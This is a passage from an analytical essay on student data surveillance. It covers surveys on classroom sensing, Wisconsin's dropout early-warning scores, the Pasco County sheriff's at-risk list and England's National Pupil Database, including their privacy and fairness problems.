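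Han and colleagues conclude that autonomy and privacy outweighed the perceived benefits for learning, but the wording of their question supports a weaker conclusion. Students compared their worry about having no choice with their worry that the technology wouldn't work, and someone who wants to refuse a program has little reason to care how well it teaches. Nobody asked them whether they would accept a camera in return for a benefit such as a better grade.

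The low rank of fairness is surprising, given the evidence that detectors make more errors for some groups. Students may not know about these errors, or they may prefer to avoid sensing rather than make it fairer. Some raised the problem in their comments, though. One autistic student expected to attract unnecessary attention because of unusual facial expressions and a lack of normal eye contact.

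### From imagined systems to real ones

In *I never knew what Provena did*, Tran, Brown and Price (2026) surveyed students whose university had actually recorded them for a semester. This matters because people often misjudge how they will feel about something they haven't tried. The students were taking an introductory programming course at a large American university and had to use Provena for their homework. Provena logs keystrokes as students write code, so that an instructor can replay how they wrote it and look for signs of cheating.

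Of the 73 students in the analysis, 22% felt pressure from the recording and 18% often thought about it. Only 14% said it made them less willing to experiment or make mistakes, and 70% would have been happy to keep using the program if it had no bugs. Some valued the recording as proof that they had done their own work. Half worried that the program might treat their normal habits as suspicious.

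These students were much calmer than those in the video experiment, but the two groups aren't directly comparable. Keystrokes are less personal than faces, and the instructors didn't use the logs to accuse anyone that semester. Fewer than half of the course's students answered, and those who disliked Provena may have been less likely to answer. Some had also misunderstood the program, including one who felt no pressure because he or she thought it only counted keystrokes. Calm based on a misunderstanding is weak evidence of acceptance, because these students might feel differently if someone explained the program to them.

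The survey also contains real examples of the third step in the circle. Students had to produce a minimum number of logged events, and some pressed the space bar or added and deleted characters to reach it. One student tried to make the programming process look less messy, and another felt a need to be right the first time. Provena's designers expected honest work to include messy attempts, so a student who hid them could have looked more suspicious.

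Cameras seem to cause stronger reactions when more is at stake. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* draws on interviews with 16 American students with official disability accommodations. Several tried to sit still and control where they looked so that the software wouldn't flag them, and seven said monitoring had harmed their focus. One student, who leans towards the screen to see it better and uses a magnifier, got so many flags that the proctor ended her exam midway, although she could retake it. Others had got used to the monitoring or accepted it as a way to prevent cheating. An exam lasts only a few hours, so these interviews can't show whether students would keep controlling themselves this way through a year of lessons.

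### From adults to children

Everyone in the video experiment was over 18, and the stories came from university students and graduates. Han and colleagues expect the problems to be worse for children, who are more vulnerable and often have to attend. That seems likely for problems with consent, but it may not apply to every objection. One student in the experiment objected to a program calling a teacher for her because university students are adults. A ten-year-old is used to a teacher coming over uninvited and may be glad of it.

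The closest large survey of students is about software that American schools use to track what students do online, looking for misconduct, threats and signs of self-harm. *Hidden Harms* (2022), a research summary by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights organisation, reports that about half of the students were not comfortable expressing their true thoughts online when they knew about the monitoring. About 80% said they were more careful about what they searched for, according to Education Week (2022).

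These figures suggest that children adapt to monitoring too, as the pupils in Hangzhou did when they stopped daring to yawn. A pupil who becomes more careful may avoid searching for games, which her school would welcome, or for information about depression, which could leave her without help.

### From dislike to harm

Neither of Han's studies measured learning. The students in the experiment predicted that sensing would distract them and make their learning less efficient, but they could be wrong. A university could test this prediction by randomly assigning some tutorial groups to use a detector for a term, telling the students about it, and comparing their exam results with those of the other groups. Han and colleagues worry that long trials of this kind could harm students. A short trial with volunteers would reduce that risk, but the volunteers would probably be the students who minded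 sensing least.

In the American survey, 13% of students at schools with monitoring software said the software had outed them or an LGBTQ student they knew. Several may have been thinking of the same classmate, so the share of students who were outed could be much smaller. But being outed can do serious damage that doesn't show up in exam results.

Students' dislike of being sensed also matters somewhat, even without proof of harm, because a university that asks adults for consent has to accept that some will refuse simply because they don't want to be watched.

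### What students are willing to share

Students don't reject all data collection. Martínez Moreno, Christen and Bernstein (2026), in *Towards an AI Buddy for every University Student?*, asked 926 students at the University of Zurich about an imaginary AI assistant that would accompany them throughout their studies. Most were inclined to use it, with an average of 4.79 on a scale from 1 to 7. What they would share depended on the type of data and who would receive it:

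| Would share | | Would give access to | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic schedule | 80.0% | Themselves | 91.4% |
| Learning preferences | 71.0% | The assistant's developers | 69.3% |
| Academic records | 52.5% | Academic researchers | 57.1% |
| Personal schedule | 34.6% | University officials, for administration | 38.7% |
| Browsing history | 12.2% | University officials, for assessment | 23.2% |
| Trace data | 8.7% | External companies | 5.0% |

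This pattern fits Nissenbaum's theory well. Students found it less acceptable for the same university officials to receive their data for assessment than for administration. This difference also supports her recent inclination to add use as a parameter. Trace data ranked last, although it is the easiest data for teaching software to collect and many student profiles depend on it.

Students who are willing to use the assistant may not always be choosing freely. If other students were gaining an advantage from it, 58% would feel compelled to use it too. A university that treated these students as having consented would include some who agreed because they were afraid of falling behind.

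*Exploring Student Expectations and Confidence in Learning Analytics* (Asatryan, Neugebauer and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 553 students at a German university, conducted in 2022 and 2023, about learning analytics, the use of student data to understand and improve learning. The services it covered included a complete profile of a student's learning across every module. On a scale from 1 to 7, students' desire for such services averaged 5.33, and their desire for data protection averaged 5.91. Data protection included consent before the university used identifiable data and again before it used the data for a new purpose.

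Students differed in ways that the overall averages don't show. The researchers sorted them into four groups. The "cautious" group wanted data protection (average 6.19) far more than learning analytics (3.68), while the "enthusiasts" wanted both (6.34 and 6.01). A single policy would therefore disappoint many students, but giving them a real choice could suit both groups.

Both surveys asked about imaginary or future services, and neither offered students a system that films their faces. Of everything in the questionnaire, the German students least expected teachers to have a duty to help them if the data showed they were at risk of failing.

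## At-risk labels from school records in Wisconsin and Pasco County

In Wisconsin, too, teachers had no duty to help a student whose data showed a risk of failing. From 2012 to 2023, the state's education department estimated each younger pupil's chance of finishing high school on time and sent the results to schools. Over roughly the same years, the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, searched similar school records, added histories of abuse, and listed children it thought might become criminals. Both systems relied on attendance, discipline and academic results, and needed no cameras or microphones. They differed mostly in who received the data and why.

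### How Wisconsin turned school records into a label

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) gave pupils in grades 6 to 9 (roughly ages 11 to 15) a score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 meant that 60% of earlier pupils with similar data had graduated within four years of starting high school. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's help page for schools, *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, lists the main inputs as the previous year's absences, suspensions, changes of school, and results in the state's English and mathematics tests. The department also used the pupil's school and "a combination of student demographic attributes". Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), to whom the department gave its data and models, count over 40 inputs in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, including race, gender, family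 income and the share of non-White pupils in the year group.

Every year the department built new models from the five latest year groups whose outcomes it knew. For eighth graders in 2020–21, these were the pupils who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. The system labeled pupils high risk if their score plus a margin of error, nearly always about 3 points, was below a threshold of 78.5. In practice, this meant a score under 75.5. Pupils who scored above 81.5 were labeled low risk, and those in between moderate risk. Each year about 11% of pupils were labeled high risk and 6% moderate risk.

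School staff who logged in to the state's data portal could see a list of pupils with their scores and labels, or open a "Student Profile" page for one pupil. The page rated attendance, behaviour, mobility and test results separately. These ratings could hide a pupil's circumstances. More than 20 days of absence "for any reason" produced a high-risk attendance rating, so a girl recovering from an operation got the same rating as a truant. Two changes of school in a year produced a high-risk mobility rating, whether a landlord had evicted the family or the army had posted a parent elsewhere. When the pandemic stopped the state tests in 2020, the department reused old results and scored the next year's eighth graders on tests they had taken in sixth grade.

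The department knew the scores were incomplete. It called them a starting point for inquiry and urged schools to add more recent local information. Perdomo and colleagues found that counsellors mainly used the scores to decide which new ninth graders to look at first. That is a sensible use for a rough indicator, but it meant the scores had the most influence on pupils the counsellors had never met.

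### False alarms and race

In April 2023, the American technology news site The Markup (2023) published *False Alarm*, an investigation of DEWS. The site had obtained the department's internal tests through public records requests. In one test, nearly three quarters of the pupils who DEWS had predicted would not graduate on time did graduate on time.

Perdomo and colleagues' figures are similar. They followed about 215,000 pupils and found that nearly 97% of those with a low-risk label graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate group and just under 70% of the high-risk group. For 1,000 typical pupils, that works out roughly as follows:

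| Label | Pupils | Graduated on time | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 110 | 77 | 33 |
| Moderate risk | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Low risk | 830 | 805 | 25 |

Pupils labeled high-risk were about ten times as likely as those labeled low-risk to miss on-time graduation, so the label had predictive value. But most high-risk pupils graduated on time, and more than a third of all pupils who didn't had a low-risk label.

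Three quarters of pupils with a score of 75 should graduate, but they still counted as high risk, so a high-risk label on a pupil who graduated was not necessarily an error. Some pupils who did not graduate on time may have finished a year later without ever dropping out. A teacher who sees "high risk" in something called a dropout warning system could easily read more into the label than the calculation supports.

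The Markup also obtained a summary of the department's 2021 equity analysis. The false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for White pupils, and 18 points higher for Hispanic pupils. The summary didn't include the actual rates. The department hadn't told schools about the finding.

Perdomo and colleagues found that DEWS scores were too pessimistic for all pupils, but more so for White pupils, which at first seems the opposite of the earlier finding. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, White pupils scored around 35 and non-White pupils closer to 60. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would therefore reach the White pupils sooner, although both groups needed help equally.

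Both findings can be true, as an invented example shows. Suppose that DEWS labels 50 of 100 Black pupils and 5 of 100 White pupils as high risk:

| | High-risk labels | Labelled pupils who graduate | All pupils who graduate | Share of labels that are wrong | Share of graduates with a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black pupils | 50 | 32 | 80 | 64% | 40% |
| White pupils | 5 | 4 | 95 | 80% | 4% |

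At-risk labels given to White pupils are wrong more often than those given to Black pupils, but among pupils who will graduate, Black pupils are ten times as likely as White pupils to be labelled. The department's result is consistent with Perdomo and colleagues' curves if the department measured the share of graduates who had been labelled. The Markup's description could also mean the share of labels that were wrong, in which case the two results would be hard to reconcile.

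Which of the two problems is worse depends on the label's effect. If it brings tutoring, the main injustice is that non-White pupils wait behind equally needy White pupils. If it mostly lowers teachers' expectations, the injustice is to the many Black pupils who are labeled at risk but would have graduated anyway.

The system's use of race also raised a legal problem. Kristin Woelfel, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told The Markup that a government may use race only in a way that is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing dropout might be such an interest, but the state would have to show that the system served it.

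### A natural experiment at the threshold

DEWS gave the high-risk label to pupils who were already less likely to graduate, so comparing graduation rates across labels can't show whether the label helped. Perdomo and colleagues therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. A pupil whose score plus margin is 78.4 gets the high-risk label, and one at 78.6 gets the moderate label. The two pupils should otherwise be similar, so which label each receives is close to random. If the high-risk label leads to useful help, the graduation rate should be clearly higher just below the cut-off than just above it.

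To measure the jump, the researchers fitted a straight line to the results on each side of the cut-off:

graduated = α + τH + γd + βdH

Here *d* is the pupil's distance from the cut-off, and *H* is 1 for a pupil with the high-risk label and 0 for one with the moderate label. The terms with γ and β let graduation vary with the score, at a different slope on each side of the cut-off. The coefficient τ is the gap between the two lines at the cut-off, which estimates the effect of the label. The analysis used the 1,888 pupils within one point of the cut-off, in districts that logged in to the portal at least once a year.

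The high-risk label was estimated to raise graduation rates by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). The estimate for moving from low to moderate risk was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). An effect of 5 points would be valuable, since it is about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect. If the estimate had stayed the same, the researchers would have needed about twice as many pupils near the cut-off to exclude zero.

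The Markup claimed in its subtitle that the algorithms "don't work", which is stronger than the evidence supports, because the study failed to prove a benefit but didn't rule one out. It also measured only the effect of getting one label rather than the other, for pupils near the cutoff. A pupil with a score of 30 might have benefited more or less from her label.

The researchers couldn't see what schools did with the labels. The department recommended that schools start with high-risk pupils but didn't require it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that nobody systematically recorded what help pupils then received. If the label really had no effect, nobody can tell whether the help didn't work or pupils never received it.

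### Whether schools needed a score for each pupil

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state could have found the same pupils without scoring individuals. They trained two models on about 160,000 pupils and tested them on another 40,000. One used everything, including each pupil's absences, test results and race. The other used only facts about the pupil's surroundings, such as the size of the school, its average mathematics score and the median income in the district. They then looked at the 11% of pupils whom each model rated lowest:

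| | All data | School and district data only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Average attendance | 88% | 91% |
| Test scores, in standard deviations below the mean | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Share of boys | 63% | 52.5% |

The researchers argue that the difference hardly matters for deciding whom to help. Suppose tutoring raises anyone's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, unless it is already close to 100%. Then tutoring 100 pupils from either group would produce five more graduates, and the state wouldn't need detailed records on each child to choose whom to tutor.

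This conclusion depends on how the help works. If tutoring instead prevented a fixed share of failures, the model with all the data would do about a fifth better, because 39 of every 100 pupils in its group would fail without help, compared with 32 in the other group. Perdomo and colleagues think the effect could just as well be greater in the second group, whose members are closer to graduating, but nobody has measured which group tutoring helps more.

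The school-level approach works in Wisconsin because the state's schools are so unequal. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the pupils who leave without a diploma, and over 90% of the pupils in those five qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. Within a single school, race, gender and test scores are only weakly related to graduation. The researchers warn against assuming the same is true in places like New York City.

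A school-level list overlooks struggling pupils in good schools. In the test, the full model gave about 10% of pupils less than a 90% chance of graduating even though the school-level model didn't mark them as high risk. The list also doesn't show a counsellor which pupils in a school to call first. It is better suited to deciding where to hire counsellors or reduce class sizes.

One pupil in The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) was shocked that an algorithm used race to predict pupils' futures. The pupil thought the state should use such data to improve places like the schools on the north side of Milwaukee instead of labelling the children who attend them.

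### How a sheriff's office used similar records

The Pasco County school district had its own early warning system, which tracked every pupil's grades, attendance and behaviour. The district also paid the sheriff $2.3 million a year to station 32 deputies in its middle and high schools, and gave the sheriff's office access to the system. In November 2020, the Tampa Bay Times revealed how the office used that access.

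The office's intelligence manual stated that most police departments can't know whether a child has "low intelligence" or comes from a "broken home", but that "fortunately, these records are available to us". Staff combined the school data with the state's child welfare database, which police could use to investigate abuse and find missing children, and with the office's own files on runaways, curfew violations, custody disputes and friendships between children. The system rated each child in 16 categories as on track, at risk, off track or critical.

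The Florida Second District Court of Appeal's *Cair Florida, Inc. v. Nocco, Sheriff of Pasco County* (2025) lists the manual's factors, which included grades, credits, absences, discipline referrals, arrests and "delinquent friends". They also included being the victim of a crime, physical or sexual abuse, neglect, and having a parent or other relative in prison. The manual's stated aim was to find young people "destined to a life of crime" before they became prolific offenders.

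In Pasco County, a single D put a pupil at risk on grades, and three absences in a quarter put a pupil at risk on attendance. A pupil with three absences every quarter would have missed 12 days in the year, which the Wisconsin department rated as low risk. But one at-risk rating can't have been enough to put a child on Pasco's final list. The list had 420 names, from schools with more than 30,000 pupils, and far more than 420 of those pupils must have had a D.

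The criminologist David Kennedy, whose work the manual cites, told the newspaper that the link between childhood trauma and crime is "extremely weak". He expected that the vast majority of children flagged by such a method would never get into serious trouble. Many people who commit serious crimes were abused as children, but most abused children don't become criminals, so abuse alone is weak evidence of what any one child will do.

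The discipline records had also lost important context. The U.S. Department of Justice concluded in *Pasco County Schools Investigation* (2024) that the district routinely used suspensions and referrals to police to deal with behaviour that came from pupils' disabilities. One sixth grader with autism had a plan that allowed him breaks and noise-cancelling headphones. Staff didn't follow it, and they excluded him three times in less than a month. A count of disciplinary incidents would include those exclusions without showing that the school had failed to follow his plan.

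The sheriff's office replied that it used the list only to offer "mentorship" and "resources", such as fishing trips and clothes for children in need. It also said the list was meant to find children at risk of self-harm, truancy or becoming victims. The manual mentioned none of these aims. It encouraged deputies in schools to use their relationships with pupils to find "the seeds of criminal activity". One deputy's annual review praised him for filing nearly two dozen intelligence reports on conversations with at-risk children.

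In the summer of 2011, deputies made hundreds of visits to the homes of at-risk children and offered their families support. Some of that help was probably real, but the deputies also asked about local crimes and arrested children who had broken curfew or probation. Families had no way to accept the help without the questioning.

### How families found out and how the access ended

The sheriff's office didn't tell children or parents about the list, and the superintendent of schools said he hadn't known how the office used the data. Most families could learn of the list only from the newspaper. Deb Herbage, whose daughter was a straight-A student, told Education Week (2020) that she worried more about a friend's son. His school had just called home about missed deadlines during remote learning, and she could imagine a parent concluding from such a call that their child was on the list.

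It was difficult for parents to find out for certain whether their child was on the list. According to a news story reposted on a blog as *Pasco PTA use of school data to flag* (2020), the sheriff's office said that about five parents had asked for records and received them after proving their identity. One mother replied that nobody had asked her for proof. Another parent could not get any record of whether his child was on the list.

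Within weeks, the county's parent-teacher association asked for a review, and a group of teachers started a petition to delete the database (Associated Press, 2020). The PASCO Coalition (2021), an alliance of civil rights and community groups, demanded that the authorities erase every list and notify each affected child's parents in writing.

In May 2021 the school board approved a narrower agreement. Pasco County Schools' *Pasco Schools and Sheriff’s Office Update Agreement Regarding Information Sharing is Approved* (2021) explains that deputies in schools lost access to grades, attendance, discipline records and the early warning system. An analyst at the sheriff's office kept access to assess threats, and the office's crime centre kept access to everything except grades for emergencies such as a missing child. The sheriff also had to record who opened which records, when and why, and submit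 this register to the board every quarter. These limits were useful, but the announcement didn't mention erasing the existing list or notifying families.

In the same announcement, Sheriff Chris Nocco blamed the media for misinformation and said the deputies had "never relied on grades, attendance or school discipline" to identify future criminals. That claim is hard to reconcile with the office's manual, which listed all three as risk factors. Deputies may have ignored the manual, but the office could not give the Tampa Bay Times any document with instructions to read the list differently.

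Several inquiries and lawsuits followed, and most of them dealt with something other than the school list:

- The federal Department of Education opened an investigation in April 2021 into whether the data sharing broke FERPA, the student privacy law. The Future of Privacy Forum had already concluded that it did, and that it broke the sheriff's contract with the school board as well. Later accounts of the case mention no published result.
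- The Justice Department's inquiry, according to Disability Scoop's *Justice Department* (2024), shifted from data sharing to discrimination against pupils with disabilities. It ended in a settlement with the school district, which agreed to change its discipline practices.
- Four residents sued over a separate list of "prolific offenders", which was based on arrests and suspected crimes and also included teenagers. Deputies visited the people on it repeatedly and fined their families for things like long grass. Wilson (2024), in *Case Closed*, reports that in December 2024 the sheriff admitted that these visits had violated the constitution in three ways, paid a six-figure sum and promised never to resume the programme.
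- The Council on American-Islamic Relations in Florida sued for data about both lists, without names. In May 2025 the appeal court ruled that the sheriff had unlawfully withheld the records.

The sheriff's office announced in spring 2023 that it had ended the whole intelligence programme, including the list of at-risk children. It then handed over documents it had refused to release for two years on grounds such as pupils' confidentiality. The judges remarked that the office no longer seemed to consider itself bound by that confidentiality. Neither the 2024 settlement nor the 2025 ruling decided whether the school list had been legal.

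The sheriff's office still defended its approach, and Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024) quotes it crediting the programme with reducing crime. A drop in crime doesn't by itself show that the lists caused it.

### The two flows of information compared

Nissenbaum's five parameters help to locate what went wrong in Pasco County, and they also raise a smaller problem in Wisconsin:

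| | Wisconsin | Pasco County |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Public school pupils in the middle grades | Pupils at most middle and high schools |
| Sender | School districts, then the state education department | The school district and the child welfare department |
| Recipient | School administrators and counsellors | Deputies in schools and an intelligence analyst |
| Type of information | Attendance, test results, discipline, moves, demographics, and an inferred chance of graduating | Grades, attendance, discipline, abuse histories, and an inferred risk of crime |
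| Transmission principle | Districts report to the state, and schools choose whether to look | The agreement requires confidentiality and lawful use, and nobody informs the families |

Most of the data sharing in Wisconsin fits the norms of schooling. Attendance and test results move within the school system, and the people who receive them can arrange tutoring. The inferred score is unusual. A parent who expects the school to know about her son's absences may not expect it to hold a score that also depends on his race and on how similar pupils did years ago.

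In Pasco County, the type of information, the recipient and the transmission principle all changed. The welfare department held a child's abuse history to protect her, and supporters of combining British records also want to protect children. The sheriff's office, however, counted the abuse as evidence against the victim.

The recipient is harder to classify because a deputy in a school has two roles. Under FERPA, a school can treat the deputy as a school official, who may read pupils' records. But in most circumstances deputies may not pass the records on to colleagues, or use them in a criminal investigation without a parent's permission. LeRoy Rooker, who oversaw student privacy at the federal education department for more than two decades, said police may see one pupil's record in certain situations but a school "can't just give every student's record out".

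A deputy who reads a boy's grades to find him a tutor and one who reads them to decide whether to watch him would have identical entries in the table, because they differ only in how they use the grades, and Nissenbaum's original parameters leave out use. The agreement didn't settle how the sheriff could use the data either. It allowed "official law enforcement purposes", and when a reporter asked the superintendent how the sheriff used the data, he replied that he had to assume it was for those purposes.

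The superintendent also had a serious argument for sharing, because Florida required schools and police to exchange information about threats after a former student shot dead 17 people at a Parkland high school in 2018. The emergency access in the 2021 agreement serves that purpose with far less data, because a deputy must record a reason for opening a pupil's file.

### Whether labels change how teachers treat students

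The best-known evidence that a label can change a child's results comes from an experiment in *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and the school principal Lenore Jacobson. They gave pupils at a California elementary school an ordinary intelligence test and told the teachers that it could identify children who were about to make rapid progress. They then picked about a fifth of the pupils at random and named them to the teachers as those children.

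By the end of the school year, the named children had gained 12.2 IQ points on average and the others 8.4. The gap came almost entirely from the two youngest grades. In first grade, the named children gained 27.4 points and the others 12.0. There was no reliable difference from third grade up. Critics such as the psychologist Robert Thorndike soon objected that the test was unsuitable for children so young and had produced implausible scores.

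Later reviews found smaller effects. Stephen Raudenbush combined 18 such experiments in 1984 and found an average effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation, or less than 2 IQ points. The effect depended on how well the teachers knew the children, and almost disappeared when they had taught a class for more than two weeks before hearing the false prediction. Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed the field in 2005 and concluded that teachers' expectations sometimes fulfil themselves, but the effects are usually small. Expectations mostly match later results because teachers judge their pupils fairly accurately. The effects may be larger for pupils from stigmatised groups.

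Raudenbush's result suggests that a label has the most influence on someone who doesn't yet know the student. A teacher who has known a girl since September has better evidence than a risk score, but a counsellor sorting new ninth graders in August, as in Wisconsin, has little else to go on. The same is true of Hanna's new mathematics teacher.

These experiments mostly tested flattering labels, since it would be unethical to tell teachers that randomly chosen children are likely to fail. The Wisconsin cut-off unintentionally came close to assigning such labels at random. If the high-risk label had badly discouraged teachers or pupils, graduation rates should have dropped at the cut-off. The confidence interval makes a drop of more than 2 percentage points unlikely. The label could still have done harm that extra help offset or that graduation rates don't show.

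Madaio and colleagues object that "dropout" has long been a stigmatising category with a racial history, and that even correct predictions continue the stigma. The weak average effects in the experiments don't refute this, because a pupil can find a label humiliating without getting lower marks. But the objection is weaker for a score that leads to a quiet offer of tutoring than for one on a sheriff's list. A school that refused to make any predictions would also notice too late that some pupils need help.

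### Early-warning programmes that helped

Labels seem to do more good when staff also have a set process for acting on them. In 2014–15, the US Department of Education ran a trial with 73 high schools and about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states. Randomly chosen schools started an early-warning programme, in which a team met regularly to review students' data, choose a form of support and check whether it was working. Faria and colleagues (2017) found that after one year, 10% of students in the programme schools were chronically absent, compared with 14% in the others. The course failure rate was also lower, at 21% compared with 26%.

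The programme had no detectable effect on suspensions or on the share of students with low average grades, and many schools had trouble implementing it. One year was too short to measure graduation. Perdomo and colleagues mention another randomised trial, in 41 schools over two years, with similar findings. The benefits so far are modest and relate more to attendance and passing courses than to graduation.

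These programmes don't always need machine learning. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) points out that a school can set a simple rule, such as a warning whenever a student's average falls below a certain level. A student can dispute such a warning more easily than a score that combines 40 inputs. But a school that uses a simple rule gives up some advantages of machine learning, which, the paper notes, can find patterns staff would overlook and lets small districts borrow data from larger ones.

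### Where such prediction stands in 2025 and 2026

Wisconsin switched its system off on 12 October 2023, half a year after The Markup's investigation. In its letter to districts, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction called this a pause to explore tools that meet schools' current needs, and didn't mention the criticism. In August 2026, its help page still carried a notice that the scores were unavailable and the department was evaluating the system's future. Schools are to use local data in the meantime.

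In 2024–25, 92% of Wisconsin students graduated on time, the highest rate since the state began counting this way in 2009–10, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *New, certified student data available on DPI’s WISEdash Public Portal*. The high rate doesn't show that DEWS was useless, because most of these students had received scores in middle school before the pause, and many other things affect graduation.

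The approach remains common elsewhere. By 2015 about half of American public schools had some kind of early warning system, and universities have adopted the idea. For *This is not a data problem*, McConvey and Guha (2024) interviewed 33 students, staff and managers at Centennial College in Ontario, where McConvey also works. The college used several algorithms to identify at-risk students, mainly to allocate scarce resources. It also stored detailed profiles with no definite purpose, and staff couldn't say who owned the data or decided how it was used, whereas in Wisconsin a department could switch the system off.

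US law could still permit another list like Pasco County's. Hurkadli and Stewart (2026) note in *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* that FERPA lets schools share records without consent with any official who has a "legitimate educational interest", a term schools define themselves. FERPA also allows disclosure in emergencies and to some juvenile justice officials, and it doesn't require schools to collect or keep less data. Enforcement has become less certain because the Trump administration has been moving, closing or redeploying parts of the Department of Education, including the Student Privacy Policy Office.

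## England's National Pupil Database

The National Pupil Database (NPD) is a government collection of records on people who went to school in England, most of them since the 2001–02 school year. The Department for Education (DfE) builds it by linking data from schools and local councils to exam results. In 2020 it contained over 21 million names, according to Persson's *Unlawful, unsafe and unaccountable*. Persson directs defenddigitalme, a group that campaigns for children's data rights.

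The National Pupil Database (NPD) is a borderline case of a student profile, because the Department for Education uses it for research and statistics, not to teach or grade pupils. But most of its entries come from files that schools do use for teaching and grading, and the government has also used pupil records to look for particular families.

### One pupil's record

Hanna, the invented pupil who looked after her grandfather, would have a record in the NPD if she went to state schools in England. It would begin in nursery, where the software that holds the school's registers and pupil files, called a management information system (MIS), would generate a 13-character unique pupil number for her. When she changed schools, her old school would send the number to the new one in an electronic file.

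Three times a year, each school sends the DfE a set of entries from its MIS in a census. The Department for Education's *Data items 2026 to 2027* lists them for the current school year. The department adds test and exam results, and later links the record to data from universities and the tax system. The record grows roughly like this:

| Stage | Examples of what the record gains |
|---|---|
| Nursery | Hours of funded childcare, grounds for the funding (such as low income or disability), a first assessment |
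| Primary school | Ethnicity, first language, free school meals, special educational needs, absences, test results |
| Secondary school | Suspensions and exclusions with reasons, transfers to other schools, exam results |
| Sixth form | Courses, bursaries for vulnerable or poorer students |
| Early adulthood | College or university records, employment and earnings |

At 14, Hanna gets a second number from the Learning Records Service (LRS), a separate DfE database of qualifications that colleges and training providers can search. The chain of records is deliberately broken only when a child is adopted. The child then receives a new pupil number with no link to the old one, and the adoptive parents decide whether to tell the school that the child was in care.

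The national record contains less than the school's own file. It wouldn't include Hanna's late homework or her D at the end of term, and it would probably omit the reason for both. Schools report young carers only in the spring census, which falls on 21 January in 2027. Hanna's late work began in February, and by summer her grandfather had a paid carer, so no spring census would fall while she was caring for him. If the school marked her as a carer and forgot to remove the mark, the next spring census would still list her as one, about half a year after she had stopped.

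### Judgements, guesses and default answers

Some entries are less certain than they look. Privacy International's *From Playground to Database* reports that some schools were once advised to guess a pupil's ethnicity if the parents hadn't stated it. The DfE now forbids this, and families can refuse to answer. Schools may still guess whether a pupil's first language is English when parents don't reply, but they must record the guess with a code that means "believed to be".

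Schools can record a pupil's type of special educational need without a specialist's assessment, so an entry for autism may come from a clinical diagnosis or from the school's own view. Schools can use a separate code when they are still assessing a pupil's main need, but the DfE reserves it for very rare cases. The census records at most two needs per pupil.

Suspension records lose more context. A school can give up to three reasons, in no particular order, from a fixed list. The DfE's examples of "physical assault against a pupil" include both wounding and "obstruction and jostling", so a researcher who reads the code in twenty years can't tell which happened. The longer list that took effect in autumn 2026 keeps a little more detail, with separate reasons for vaping, phone use and misogynistic behaviour. A teacher still has to decide whether a remark was misogynistic or just rude.

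Other entries may be defaults rather than anyone's decision. The field for children of armed forces personnel is set to "no" until somebody changes it, although a code for "unknown" exists. School software may also record by default that every infant pupil ate a school lunch on census day. The young carer field has a better default, "not declared".

### What a family can see and correct

Hanna can ask the Department for Education (DfE) for a copy of her record. The DfE's privacy notice, *National Pupil Database (NPD)* (2022), says the department will try to answer within a month, or three months for complex requests, and may ask for proof of identity. She can also request corrections and, in some circumstances, object to the use of her data or ask for its erasure.

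The right to correction covers inaccurate information. A wrong address is easy to prove, but a family that disputes a suspension for "challenging behaviour" would have to argue again about what happened in a classroom, perhaps years later. The school is usually the better place to start, since the entry comes from its management information system.

A school that cancels an exclusion must still report it and give the reason for cancelling it, such as new evidence. From spring 2027, schools will also report the outcomes of formal reviews. These additions put the exclusion in context, but they mean that a wrongly excluded pupil keeps the exclusion on her record beside the correction.

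Consent plays a small part. Parents can withhold a child's ethnicity or first language, and can limit what the school gives youth services to the child's name, address and date of birth and the parents' names and addresses. But a school doesn't need consent to report Hanna as a young carer, although the DfE tells it to respect the wishes of the pupil and her parents.

### From "indefinitely" to old age

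An older guide from the Department for Education stated that data protection law allowed it to keep pupil data "indefinitely" for research. Privacy International repeated in October 2025 that the department keeps named records indefinitely. That is out of date. The 2022 privacy notice already set a limit, and the Department for Education's *DfE retention schedule*, updated in June 2026, states that data "cannot be retained indefinitely". The limits are still long:

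| Record | How long the DfE keeps it |
|---|---|
| NPD | Until three years after state retirement age (currently age 70) |
| Education linked to earnings | Until age 80 |
| LRS | Until age 80, or seven years after the person's last course if that is later |
| Children in council care | Until age 75 |
| Attendance at free breakfast clubs | 15 years |

Under these rules, a suspension at 13 stays in the NPD for 57 years. Pupils who were 16 in 2001–02 are now about 40, so the limit won't remove much data until the 2050s. The DfE reviews its policy every year and could shorten the period before then, but a higher retirement age would lengthen it.

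The Office for National Statistics (ONS) and the UK Data Service hold copies for researchers, with names replaced by codes. They keep these copies for as long as researchers need them, with no fixed end date.

### Addresses for immigration enforcement

In 2015 the DfE agreed that the Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, could request details of up to 1,500 pupils a month. The Home Office wanted addresses and school details to trace families it had lost contact with or suspected of being in the country illegally. The public learned of the agreement only in December 2016, through a freedom of information request.

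By then the DfE had also added questions about each pupil's nationality and country of birth to the school census. The original agreement provided for sharing nationality data, but the departments removed that provision in October 2016. Campaigners urged parents to refuse to answer the questions, and the DfE dropped them from the census in 2018.

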